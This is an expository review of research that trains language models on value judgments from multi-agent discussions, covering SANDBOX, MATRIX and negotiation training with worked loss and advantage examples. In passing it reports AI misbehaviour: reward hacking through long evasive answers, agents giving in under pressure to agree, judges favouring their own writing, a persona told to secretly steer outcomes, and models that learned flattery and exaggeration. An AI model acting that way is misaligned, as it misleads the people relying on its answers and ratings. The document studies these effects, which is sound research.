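# Consensus among language models as a source of value judgments for alignment training

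## How discussions among language models become training data

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training alone makes a poor assistant, so developers then train the model on examples of how it should respond. The aim of this later stage is alignment, which *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values.

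Companies at first got training examples by paying people to write good answers or to compare answers that a model had written. Models now supply many of these examples. In one recent line of research, several language models discuss an ethical or social question, and researchers use their consensus to train another model, in place of a human judgment about what is fair or permissible.

### The examples and how training uses them

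*Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes two main forms of alignment data. An instruction-response pair consists of a request and a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. Preference data consists of a request, several possible answers and a judgment about which is best. Its basic unit is the preference pair, which contains two answers to the same request and a label marking the better one.

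Developers can train a model directly on preference pairs, raising the probability that it produces the preferred answer and lowering that of the other. Or they can first use the pairs to train a separate reward model that scores any answer, then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that score higher. The second method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the labels come from people.

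A preference pair records which of two answers was preferred, but not how strongly. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer need not be right, only better than the alternative shown. In early work at the AI company Anthropic, labelers marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model's training used only which answer they preferred. Losing the strength of the preference hardly matters for a question about grammar, but on moral questions, a narrow verdict and one that almost nobody would dispute can become the same kind of training example.

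### Why developers want labels from models

The most obvious reason to use preference labels from models instead of people is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Human labels also take time to collect. A small contract with a data company might run for six weeks and cost around $500,000, and teams often discard much of the early data. Cao and colleagues add that as models improve, people find it harder to tell which of two answers is better.

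AI feedback means ratings or preferences that a model gives in place of a person. The method became popular with *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which researchers at Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels for harm. They wrote a short list of principles and had a model use them to compare answers. One motive was to avoid collecting new human labels each time the objective changes. If a developer decides that the assistant should refuse less often, for example, a model can relabel everything under the new principles. Anthropic still uses AI feedback. According to *Claude's new constitution*, its model Claude uses the company's current statement of principles to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

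Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. People contradict each other and make mistakes, many of which average out in a large sample, but a model's bias affects every label it gives. The rule somewhat understates human bias. Ji and colleagues note that annotators' cultural backgrounds also introduce biases, and that a single reward model may not represent the values of a diverse society well.

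A panel of models might correct the bias of a single model. The hope is that if each model starts from a different position and has to respond to the others, their discussion will expose what any one of them missed.

### Discussion on questions with an answer key

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) made discussion among models popular for the more modest purpose of getting sums and facts right. Three copies of a model each answered the same question alone, then read the others' answers and answered again. On arithmetic problems, a single copy got 67.0% right, a majority vote among separate copies got 69.0%, and two rounds of debate got 81.8%. On school mathematics, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. The copies usually agreed in the end, though sometimes on a wrong answer, and the paper noted how "agreeable" the models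 were. It also suggested that the output of debates could be used as training data.

In later work on such set-ups, an agent is a language model that takes part in the discussion, often with a memory of earlier turns or a role. A persona is the description of a person or a goal that the agent is told to adopt. Some researchers place many agents in a sandbox, a closed simulation that records their exchanges (one such system is called SANDBOX). Deliberation, a word borrowed from political theory, means an exchange of reasons after which the participants may revise their judgments. It is a stronger term than discussion, because agents can exchange messages and change their verdicts without being influenced by the reasons given.

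Du and colleagues could see that some agreements were wrong because arithmetic problems have known answers, which value questions lack. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had commercial models assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from a Reddit forum, picking the posts on which human commenters disagreed most. Under the standard instructions, the models' top priority was "to determine the correct verdict", but nothing in the experiment could establish which verdict was correct.

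Human opinion could serve as the answer key instead, but people often disagree too. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Any two of them agreed on which action was preferable only 65% to 69% of the time. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.32 to 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When asked what would be best for the person in the story, the same annotators reached a kappa of 0.92. So they had understood the stories but disagreed about the ethics. Three annotators are very few, but the difference between the two kappa results is large. Because people disagree this much about which action is preferable, a "human label" for such a dilemma can be the view of two people against a third.

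### An average, a vote and an agreement

The *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) lists the usual ways to combine several models' judgments of the same question into one result: a majority vote to choose among answers, an average for numerical scores, or a debate that runs until the models agree, with a vote as the fallback in some systems. Only a debate that ends in agreement produces consensus, though writers often use the word for all of these results. Votes and averages are forms of aggregation, which combines separate judgments by a rule and doesn't require any model to change its judgment.

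An example shows the difference. One dilemma in the training set of *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) involves a coworker who keeps taking credit for shared ideas in meetings. You can confront them privately, raise it publicly or let it go. Suppose five agents rate the private and public options out of ten. Three give the private option 6 and the public option 5. The other two give the private option 2 and the public option 9, on the grounds that only a public correction will work.

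| Way of combining the judgments | Result |
|---|---|
| Average rating | Public challenge, 6.6 against 4.4 |
| Majority vote | Private talk, by three to two |
| Negotiated agreement | Possibly a new answer: talk privately first, and speak up in the meeting if it happens again |

The same five opinions would thus produce opposite labels under the average and the vote, and negotiation might lead the agents to an answer that none of them gave at the start. A dataset built in any of these ways could be described as the "consensus of five models".

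The choice of decision rule has measurable effects on checkable tasks. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) changed only the decision rule and kept the model and questions fixed. Agents running on a small Llama model solved an average of 54.8% of murder-mystery puzzles with voting rules and 28.4% with consensus rules. On a hard test of general knowledge, consensus did better, scoring 36.0% to voting's 31.1%. One rule, which let each agent approve any number of answers, failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents tended to approve everything.

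On the legal questions in *L-MAD* (2026), larger models generally did better when they had to reach agreement, while smaller models did better when they voted. Under pressure to agree, the small models often adopted the first or dominant line of reasoning even when it was badly flawed. The same can presumably happen in a discussion of ethics, where no accuracy score would reveal it.

### One dilemma, from prompt to preference pair

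The coworker dilemma can also illustrate how a discussion becomes training data. Real systems differ in the details, but most follow roughly the same steps, and people make choices about values at several of them.

The first step is choosing what to ask. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write 1,100 dilemmas, 30% about high-stakes professional decisions, 40% about personal relationships and 30% about small matters of etiquette. The wording of a question also limits the answers. The question about the coworker offers three courses of action but not going to the manager, which may be the obvious step in some workplaces and a betrayal in others. Its wording also presupposes that the coworker really is taking credit unfairly.

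The agents then give their first answers, which earlier training has already influenced. Developers trained the underlying models to be helpful and inoffensive by their own company's standards. In *Learning to Negotiate* the two agents are copies of one model, and Kaesberg and colleagues likewise use a single model for all the agents in a discussion. The agents in these discussions therefore share any leaning from that training.

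Personas are meant to supply the missing variety. Anantaprayoon and colleagues had a model write 25 pairs of opposing personas, such as one that follows protocol strictly and one that improvises, or one that reasons from data and one that judges by emotion. If agents with that last pair of personas discussed the coworker problem, one might propose keeping a written record of who suggested what, and the other might propose a friendly talk over coffee. Whether a person or a model writes the personas, the choice of personas determines which conflicts the discussion can contain. In this example, neither agent represents the coworker, who may remember the meetings differently.

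The agents then discuss their proposals. The emotional agent writes that a secret record would feel like a trap, and the data-minded agent replies that a friendly chat leaves no record to cite if the habit continues. Each may revise its proposal. Suppose they agree on a private talk, followed by a shared note after each meeting that lists who proposed what.

The discussion needs a rule for when to stop, and that rule implies a view about disagreement. Kaesberg and colleagues tried requiring agreement from more than half the agents, more than two thirds, and all of them. In *Learning to Negotiate*, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, checks after each turn whether the agents have a concrete plan that both can accept. If they have none after seven turns, the reward is zero. An agent that holds out on principle therefore earns no more than one that wanders off the subject, and training discourages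 both. That may be acceptable when the agents disagree over meeting notes, but it is harder to defend when one side is asking for something it should not get.

Finally, a judge, usually another model, labels the result. It might mark the agreed plan as better than one agent's first proposal, which makes a preference pair. Anantaprayoon and colleagues instead use the judge's score, from 0 to 5, directly as the reward. Their judge scores answers for "Collective Agency", an ideal that they define through knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. A judge told to value loyalty or modesty could well rank the same answers differently. Lambert notes that models acting as judges also tend to prefer their own writing. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that bias can enter through the dilemmas and personas that models write and through the models that judge.

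The finished pair contains the question and two answers, with no record of the missing option, the absent coworker or the seven-turn limit. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns the combined effect of these choices as if it were what makes an answer good.

One open question about this kind of data is whether the discussion itself contributes anything. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the benefit of having several answers from the benefit of letting agents read each other's. Across seven benchmarks, a majority vote without discussion raised the average accuracy of a small Qwen model from 72.0% to 76.9%, and voting accounted for most of the gains that earlier work had credited to debate. In the arithmetic results of Du and colleagues, by contrast, voting added two points and debate added nearly thirteen more. Value questions have no accuracy to compare, so researchers need another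 way to tell whether agents changed their verdicts because of the reasons they read or would have changed them anyway.

Developers also need to know whose values the models' consensus matches. It might resemble the views of the general public, those of the people who labeled the models' earlier training data, or mainly the preferences of whoever chose the personas and instructed the judge. Theorists of pluralism dispute whether a single verdict is the right goal when a population is divided, but a developer who trains on such verdicts has already chosen somebody's values.

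## Simulated societies that produce training data

Research on training data from simulated societies largely began with SANDBOX, a simulated society of language models that Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. The first version came out in May 2023, when most developers still relied on human labels.

Liu and colleagues argue that people acquire values by acting, seeing how others react, and adjusting their behavior to make a better impression. Language models instead learn "in social isolation" from a fixed body of text. Liu and colleagues think this isolation is why models recite stock refusals and give in when a user wraps a harmful request in a clever prompt (a "jailbreak"). So they had models interact with one another, then trained another model on the records of those interactions.

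Liu and colleagues also wanted to avoid using a reward model, because under reinforcement learning a model can learn to give answers that score well without being good, such as long and evasive ones. They therefore collect all ratings in advance and train directly on them. This leaves no reward model to exploit during training, although any mistakes in the ratings still end up in the data.

### A round in SANDBOX

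The team built three societies, each with 100 agents on a 10 by 10 grid. The agents run on text-davinci-002 in one society, text-davinci-003 in another and GPT-4 in the third, all OpenAI models. The agents have no personas, and each one's prompt identifies it only by a number from 1 to 100, so they differ mainly in their memories of their own earlier answers.

The agents discuss 9,662 questions from a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Liu and colleagues call these "controversial societal questions", but most of the examples they print are requests for help with crimes, such as how to steal from a cash register without getting caught, and few people would disagree about those.

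In each round, one agent receives a question. The system searches that agent's memory for the most similar earlier question and, if the match is close, adds the old answer to the prompt to keep the agent consistent. The agent then drafts an answer, which goes to a random selection of other agents. Each gives reasons and two ratings from 1 to 7, one for how well the draft fits "shared social values" and one for how much it would like to keep talking to the draft's author. The system combines this feedback and returns it to the first agent, which revises its draft and stores the new version in memory.

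In their July 2023 preprint, Liu and colleagues describe a "latent rule" that is supposed to drive the process: agents should improve the impression they leave on others "by better aligning your responses with social values". The drafting and rating prompts they print don't contain this sentence, but they do define social values in the rating prompt, where an answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. Liu and colleagues hoped to see social norms emerge from discussion, but they had written the main norms into the instructions.

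Separate observer agents, which run on ChatGPT and have no memory, rate each answer before and after revision. The simulation stops when the product of the average alignment and engagement ratings no longer rises. The paper calls this state Pareto optimality, the economics term for a state where one measure can improve only if another gets worse. A plateau doesn't prove this, since it may only mean that these agents can't find more improvements under these prompts. The sample run in agi-templar's *Stable Alignment*, the project's code repository, lasted 50 rounds.

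Liu and colleagues also compared societies running on different models. Replacing a GPT-3 model of 6.8 billion parameters with one of 175 billion made no significant difference to the ratings. Models that had already been through alignment training reached higher ratings in fewer rounds. This suggests that much of what the societies appeared to work out was already in the models.

### Three stages of training

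The simulations yielded 169,000 training samples. Liu and colleagues used them to train LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, in a version called Alpaca that already knew how to follow instructions. They deliberately kept LLaMA out of the societies, because models can deteriorate when they train on their own output. The training method, Stable Alignment, has three stages:

- **Imitation** (48,800 samples). The model sees several answers to one question and learns to produce the one with the highest rating.
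- **Self-critic** (94,600 samples). The model sees a question with a good or bad answer and learns to write the feedback.
- **Realignment** (25,600 samples). The model sees a question together with a bad answer and learns to write both the feedback and a better answer.

According to the repository, 71% of the realignment samples came from the society running on text-davinci-002, presumably because its drafts needed the most correction.

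The self-critic stage uses ordinary supervised training, in which the model copies a given text. The other two use a contrastive loss, which also pushes the model away from worse answers. A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a single answer, the loss L is low when the model finds that answer likely and high when it finds it unlikely. For a group of answers to the same question, with ratings r, the combined loss is:

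total = L(best) + λ × sum of max(0, L(best) − L(i) + M × (r(best) − r(i)))

The sum covers every answer i except the best. The constant M converts a gap in ratings into a required gap in likelihood, and λ sets the weight of the penalties. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.2 and compare one top answer with three lower-rated ones.

Suppose the question is the one about the cash register, and M is 0.5. (The repository's sample command sets it to 10, but a small value keeps the sums readable.) The ratings and losses here are invented:

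| Answer | Rating | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, and suggests legal help with money problems | 6 | 2.0 | none, as the best answer |
| Refuses curtly | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 − 2.8 + 0.5 = −0.3, so 0 |
| Disapproves, but hints at a method | 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 − 2.4 + 1.5 = 1.1 |
| Explains how to do it | 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 |

The penalties add up to 4.1, so the total loss is 2.0 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 2.82. The model already finds the curt refusal sufficiently less likely than the best answer, so that answer adds nothing. The criminal advice adds the most, because the model currently finds it likelier than the best answer despite its very low rating. To reduce the total, training has to make the best answer more likely and the two bad ones less likely. (The pseudocode in the same paper averages the three differences instead of adding the penalties, which would give 2.25.)

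Unlike an ordinary preference pair, this loss preserves the strength of a preference. An answer rated two points below the best needs a smaller gap in likelihood than one rated five points below. But according to the preprint, the observers' ratings set the size of the penalty, and every observer is a copy of ChatGPT, so the strength reflects a single model's judgment. The other agents influence only the wording of the revised answers and the text of the feedback.

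### What the results compare

Liu and colleagues tested the trained model on 200 questions from the Anthropic collection used in the simulation, after checking that the simulation had included none of the 200. For an adversarial version, they added a bad answer to the end of each question. Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 10. Other tests measured how often a model selected the moral action in a short story, or the true answer to a question that invites a common misconception.

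| Model or training method | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts | Moral Stories | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, no further training | 4.34 | 3.28 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Alpaca, instruction-following only | 5.49 | 2.52 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Alpaca, copying good SANDBOX answers | 6.31 | 3.49 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| TRLX, reinforcement learning with a reward model | 5.69 | 5.22 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| DPO, direct training on preferences | 6.54 | 5.83 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
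| RRHF, training on rankings | 6.40 | 6.24 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Stable Alignment, imitation only | 6.43 | 6.27 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Stable Alignment, without realignment | 6.56 | 6.59 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Stable Alignment, all stages | 7.35 | 8.23 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ChatGPT, for reference | 7.72 | 8.43 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Stable Alignment beat the other training methods on every test, including two further tests of moral judgment, and came close to ChatGPT on the adversarial prompts. Because the other methods also had the SANDBOX data to train on, the comparison shows that Stable Alignment makes better use of that data, but not whether data from a simulated society is better than data from other sources.

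Removing the realignment stage cuts the adversarial score from 8.23 to 6.59. In that stage, the model practices turning a question plus a bad answer into a good answer, and the adversarial test closely resembles this exercise. The gain is therefore weak evidence of resistance to other kinds of attack, although that resemblance alone can't explain the smaller gains on moral stories and truthfulness. The July 2023 preprint gives the same 8.23 as a rating by GPT-4, while the published version describes the scores as human ratings. The match may be a coincidence, since most of the other adversarial scores changed between the versions.

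Stable Alignment helps less when the starting model is better. On adversarial prompts, it raised the score of Bison, the smaller of two Google PaLM 2 models, from 4.34 to 8.39. The score of the larger one, Unicorn, rose only from 8.31 to 8.44.

### What 200 prompts can show

Liu and colleagues also asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk which of two models' answers was more "socially aligned", or whether neither was clearly better. They collected 1,000 judgments for each pair of models. Raters judged Stable Alignment better than or tied with ChatGPT 66% of the time on ordinary prompts and 69% on adversarial ones. In another study, 206 American participants rated harmlessness on a seven-point scale. They gave Stable Alignment 5.52, ChatGPT 5.69 and the Alpaca model trained only to copy good answers 4.25. They also rated Stable Alignment more engaging than ChatGPT, 4.68 to 4.15.

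These are human judgments, so they are a useful check on the models' ratings of one another. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone is about plus or minus seven percentage points for a figure like 66%, which still leaves a clear advantage over the weaker methods. The sample is large enough to show that people prefer these answers to an untrained model's.

The Mechanical Turk ratings can't show whose values the model has learned. The instructions to raters define social alignment as being harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful, which is almost the same wording as the agents' rating prompt. Raters could therefore confirm that training had passed on this standard, but they couldn't say that a good answer should meet a different one. And if nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help someone rob a bank, a high score on that question is no evidence of how the model would handle a dispute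 over family duty or free speech.

### Whether the society reaches agreement

Liu and colleagues say in their appendix that each answer SANDBOX stores in memory "reflects a group consensus rather than an individual opinion", but the procedure they describe doesn't establish that the agents agree on it. One agent drafts an answer, and the others comment on it without seeing one another's comments. The system combines their feedback, and the agent that wrote the draft decides what to change. Nobody asks the others whether they accept the revised answer. Liu and colleagues plot average ratings, which can rise even if some agents still object.

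That could still be worth something if the reactions improved the answers. Liu and colleagues report that data from the full simulation led to faster learning and better alignment than data from agents without memory, going by the scores of a reward model. In a more informative test, they used data from a simulation with only one social agent:

| Training data for LLaMA-1 | Alignment, ordinary prompts | Safety on toxic prompts |
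|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 5.49 | 10.6 |
| One social agent | 7.22 | 11.5 |
| Full society | 7.35 | 13.7 |

On ordinary prompts, the single agent achieves 93% of the improvement. The remaining 0.13 points are well within the noise if the figures printed beside the scores (1.3 and 1.6) are standard deviations. On toxic prompts, the single agent achieves less than a third of the improvement. LLaMA-2 shows the same pattern. So the society may have helped with toxic prompts, but a lone agent lacks both feedback and, as Liu and colleagues point out, the opportunity to improve its answers. An agent that revised its own draft several times without feedback might have done as well as the society. Later experiments with simulated citizens include a control of that kind.

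The comparison with human learning is also weaker than it sounds, because LLaMA, the model being aligned, never interacts with anyone. It learns by imitating a fixed record of what larger models wrote, a process usually called distillation. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence that a small model can learn social alignment from larger ones. The agents in the simulated society do adjust to feedback, but only through the text in their memories. One of the trained model's printed answers contains "As an AI language model", the kind of stock line that Liu and colleagues criticize in their introduction.

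The analogy did lead Liu and colleagues to a useful kind of training record, in which a bad answer is followed by an objection and a repaired answer. Such a record contains more information than a good answer alone, and the gains from the later training stages suggest that the model used the extra information. But any objection would work, including one written by a single careful critic.

Learning from social feedback doesn't necessarily improve alignment. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media, and misalignment increased in nine out of ten cases. People also learn to flatter and exaggerate when that makes a good impression. SANDBOX guards against this by telling its raters to value honesty and harmlessness, so its good results depend on that instruction at least as much as on the agents' efforts to impress.

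Liu and colleagues warn that simulations with publicly available models "might predominantly reflect mainstream value judgments". The warning applies especially to a system in which 100 agents share one model and differ mainly in their earlier answers, because a minority view that rarely appears in the model's output will also be rare among the agents. Liu and colleagues suggest that representing some underrepresented groups may require models trained on text from those communities. They add that SANDBOX treats norms as fixed although societies change, and that they ran their experiments in English.

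### MATRIX: one model in every role

*Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) kept the idea of learning from social reactions but dropped the persistent simulated society. A monopolylogue is a show in which one performer plays all the characters. In the paper's system, MATRIX, a single model plays the people an answer would affect, and their reactions show what might happen if someone followed the answer.

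The model was Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, an open model without safety training. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal money from a bank. The model first answers as it normally would, with a list of methods. It then creates characters: a robber in financial trouble, a bank employee and a police officer. In the prompt for this step, the researchers ask for frontline workers, managers, government staff and ordinary civilians, so they influence which characters the model creates. The model can also include objects, whose condition changes when a character uses them.

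The robber now carries out the answer step by step. The same model also acts as a "social modulator", which checks whether each action is plausible, decides which characters would notice it, and writes a short critique of any harm. The employee tries to talk the robber out of it, and the officer investigates. The scene ends when no character has anything more to do, or when the user's character does something that makes no sense. The experiments limited each scene to four roles and twelve actions. The modulator summarizes the consequences, which here are danger to life, financial loss and damaged trust in banks. The model then reads the summary and rewrites its original answer.

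Running a scene for every request would be slow. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, an ordinary answer took 3.5 seconds and an answer with a simulation took 342. Pang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the rewritten answers to 6,000 helpful and 6,000 harmful requests from Anthropic's data, and on dialogues from the simulations. The model learned to reproduce these texts, without ratings or preference pairs. After training, it answered in 6 seconds without a simulation.

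When Pang and colleagues trained the model only on harmless answers, its answers beat the original model's in 89.3% of comparisons, but the figure fell to 21.4% if it then ran new simulations. When the training data also included helpful answers and the dialogues, the figures were 93.3% without a simulation and 95.6% with one. Training on answers without the dialogues had apparently damaged the model's ability to simulate the scenes that led to them.

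### How people and GPT-4 judged MATRIX

With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained 30-billion-parameter model won 58% to 74% of comparisons with GPT-3.5-Turbo, depending on the test set, and lost 21% to 33%. Pang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider helpfulness and detail as well as harmlessness. When they repeated some comparisons for harmlessness alone, the model's lead shrank. Its win rate against RLCD, a rival method that trains on contrasting answers, fell from 66% to 46%, with most of the difference becoming ties. Fuller answers evidently accounted for some of the original advantage.

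In the human evaluation, 35 volunteers each compared answers to 25 questions, giving 875 ratings per model. The questions came from a pool of 100 harmful requests, and at least eight people judged each one. Overall, the volunteers preferred both the 13-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter trained models to GPT-4. Based on this result, Pang and colleagues say that their model exceeds GPT-4 "in aligning with human values".

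The ratings support a narrower conclusion. The volunteers read scoring principles and OpenAI's usage policy before rating, so they were applying a company's rules along with their own judgment. All the questions were requests for something harmful. In one printed example, a user wants to burn a car to destroy evidence. GPT-4's answer is a one-sentence refusal, while the MATRIX model's is a long explanation of the legal, environmental and safety risks. Someone may prefer the MATRIX answer because it gives reasons for refusing, yet hold the same values as someone who prefers GPT-4's.

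Pang and colleagues also compared MATRIX with a reduced version of Stable Alignment, and MATRIX won between 73% and 80% of the time. They ran Stable Alignment's simulated society on their own uncensored model, which also rated the answers, and then trained on the highest-rated ones. This left out the contrastive loss and the realignment stage, which had produced much of Stable Alignment's advantage, so the result is weak evidence about which full system is better.

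Pang and colleagues also give a theorem on when MATRIX will do at least as well as *Constitutional AI*, where a model revises its answers by fixed principles. Let ξ be the highest chance, across all questions, that critique by the fixed principles leads to a good answer. The theorem requires √ξ < 1 − √(1 − e^(−λ)), where λ (unrelated to the one in Stable Alignment) limits how far all the MATRIX critiques together can outperform the separate ones. This condition is quite demanding, although Pang and colleagues call it easy to satisfy. Suppose each MATRIX critique would succeed 60% of the time alone. Then e^(−λ) can be no higher than about 0.6, and the theorem applies only if the fixed principles never succeed more than about 14% of the time on any question. The proof also lets the number of interactions grow without limit, whereas the experiments stopped at twelve. The theorem therefore shows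 that MATRIX does at least as well if the fixed principles perform poorly enough, but whether they do has to be settled by experiment.

### What the extra voices add

The agents in SANDBOX all comment on the same draft and apply the same standard, so adding agents mostly adds ratings and objections of a similar kind. The characters in MATRIX have different positions in the story. A bank clerk can be frightened and a customer can lose savings, and neither has to judge the answer as a whole. In the dilemma about the coworker who takes credit, MATRIX might well have created a role for the coworker, but that side of the story would still have been the model's guess.

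The experiments give some support to this use of roles. Adding characters or interactions made the revised answers harmless more often. With a single interaction, MATRIX won slightly more than half of its comparisons, and with more than four it won over 70%. It also beat a version of Du and colleagues' debate method, which has no such roles, by 77% to 12% on Anthropic's prompts. But longer scenes also give the model more text about possible harms to read before it revises. An essay of the same length on who might get hurt could have the same effect, and Pang and colleagues didn't test one.

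In another experiment, Pang and colleagues had one model write the first answer and another run the simulation, then compared the results with GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers. A 7-billion-parameter writer with a 30-billion-parameter simulator won 61% of the time, while the reverse pairing won 47%. This suggests that the improvement depends more on the knowledge of the model behind the characters than on the quality of the first draft. Pang and colleagues likewise say that MATRIX activates knowledge of social norms that the model already has, rather than creating new knowledge.

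The same limit applies to each SANDBOX society. Extra voices from one model can bring out considerations it would otherwise have overlooked, which helps if the first answer was careless, but they can't supply the values of people the model represents badly. MATRIX doesn't need its characters to agree either. The modulator looks for harm to the user or conflict with "societal values", which its prompt doesn't define, and the summary goes to the same model that wrote the first answer. If two groups in a scene had incompatible ideas of harm, the procedure would have no way to settle whose idea should count.

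### What later work took up

Both systems are now dated. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and the trained models were small even then. The systems' components have stayed in use longer than the complete designs.

One component is practice in simulated social situations, with a model as the judge. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on interactions that a language model had rated highly. The trained model became as good as a GPT-4 agent at reaching social goals, but model judges overestimated the abilities of agents trained this way. This is a reason to distrust the ratings in SANDBOX when humans haven't checked them. *MIMESIS* (2026) also uses simulation, training imitations of users as practice environments for agents.

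Others have tried to learn norms from how a group behaves. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken et al. (2023) had an assistant infer the preferences of simulated users. It learned policies for dividing goods, but they generalized poorly to a kind of good absent from training, such as grams of medicine. The company Softmax pursues social learning through a game in which teams of agents receive a collective score and have to develop shared conventions. People might not endorse a convention that helps a team win, so such a game tests cooperation more directly than it tests values.

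Interacting agents also help to find gaps in training. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues set an agent that writes difficult prompts against one that tries to answer them well. This widens the range of situations in the training data without requiring the agents to decide what is right. *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025) addresses the restriction to English by using personas linked to survey questions and agents that communicate across languages, though its purpose is to study societies, not to produce alignment data.

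Neither SANDBOX nor MATRIX rewarded agents for reaching an agreement, as Anantaprayoon and colleagues later did.

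## Training on negotiated answers and majority verdicts

In SANDBOX and MATRIX, other agents' reactions could improve an answer, but the agents did not have to agree. Anantaprayoon and colleagues give their two agents no reward unless they agree on a plan. Training therefore pushes the model to agree more often, and on plans that a judge scores highly. Other researchers have several copies of a model discuss a question, then train on the majority's final answer. Both methods train models on the results of discussion, without human labels.

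### Two copies of one model

Anantaprayoon and colleagues train Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It negotiates with a copy of itself whose weights stay fixed during the update that follows. Each side gets one persona from an opposed pair.

Some of the 25 pairs could divide people over a moral question, such as seeking everyone's consent versus acting decisively as a leader. Others differ in style, such as writing a formal business memo versus having a friendly chat. One persona puts its own gain above everything else. Another must secretly steer the outcome to benefit a third party that the question doesn't mention. If the other agent accepts a plan from either persona, the dialogue counts as a success.

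The agents argue from their personas, but both also have instructions to increase "Collective Agency", the ideal that the judge will score, and to consider what the other side seems to want. They therefore start with a shared goal. To save memory, each agent sees only the two most recent turns, so it can lose track of an objection from early in the dialogue.

GPT-4o-mini checks for agreement after each turn. Its instructions sensibly require both agents to consent explicitly to the same plan, and they don't count it as agreement if one agent orders the other around, gives in unwillingly or accepts only a vague principle. But GPT-4o-mini can judge only from the wording, so it can't distinguish an agent that gives in graciously from one that a good argument has persuaded.

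Once the two agents agree on a plan, the first writes it up with a justification, and GPT-4o-mini scores this final answer from 0 to 5. The second agent cannot check whether the write-up matches the plan it accepted.

### Eight dialogues and one update

For each dilemma, the researchers draw one pair of personas and run eight dialogues, which differ because the model chooses its words with some randomness. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares the eight with one another. Each dialogue gets an "advantage":

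advantage = (its reward − mean reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

(A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) A positive advantage makes the messages in that dialogue more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose four dialogues end in plans that score 5, three end in plans that score 4, and one ends without agreement and receives 0. The mean reward is 32/8 = 4, and the standard deviation is √2.5, or about 1.58.

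| Outcome | Dialogues | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed plan, scored 5 | 4 | 5 | +0.63 |
| Agreed plan, scored 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| No agreement after seven turns | 1 | 0 | −2.53 |

The failed dialogue's advantage is four times as large as that of each of the best dialogues, with the opposite sign. But an advantage depends on the rest of the group as well as on the outcome. If seven plans scored 5 and one scored 4, the 4 would get an advantage of −2.65, slightly lower than the failed dialogue's in the table. If all eight dialogues failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that dilemma.

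In the training run, about 3% of dialogues failed, with an average advantage of −1.69. A single failure in a group with seven good plans would usually have a more negative advantage, as in the example, so failures probably tended to cluster on the same dilemmas and personas. About a quarter of all dialogues had an advantage of exactly zero because their whole group earned the same reward. The penalty for failing to agree was strong, but most of the training signal came from the remaining 72% of dialogues, where the model learned from differences in how the judge scored successful plans.

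Every message in a dialogue gets the same advantage, so a useful proposal and an empty compliment in the same dialogue get equal credit. Anantaprayoon and colleagues apply the update to the dialogue rather than the final answer because they want to improve how the model negotiates, not how it summarizes. They also drop the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

Across 1,900 updates, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. The lowest score in each group of eight rose from about 1.6 to 3.9, while the highest reached 5 by the middle of training, so the model mostly learned to avoid bad outcomes.

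Before any training, the model already agreed with its copy 91% of the time, so the two were not in much conflict. The pair that agreed least often, at 82.5%, was an agent that wanted a perfectly orderly plan and one that wanted some randomness in it. Anantaprayoon and colleagues conclude that the personas don't create the hardest possible negotiations, and they suggest using the positions of real opposed stakeholders instead.

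### The ideal behind the score

Collective Agency comes from an earlier paper by the same group, most of whom work at the company Integral AI. The scoring rubric defines it as "the infinite expansion of agency across spacetime", with knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality as inseparable aspects. A plan scores 5 if it advances all four and weakens none. It scores 3 if it relies on implicit trade-offs, and 2 if it advances one aspect by constraining another. Under the rubric, the judge should reward "synthesis (where everyone wins more)" over compromise.

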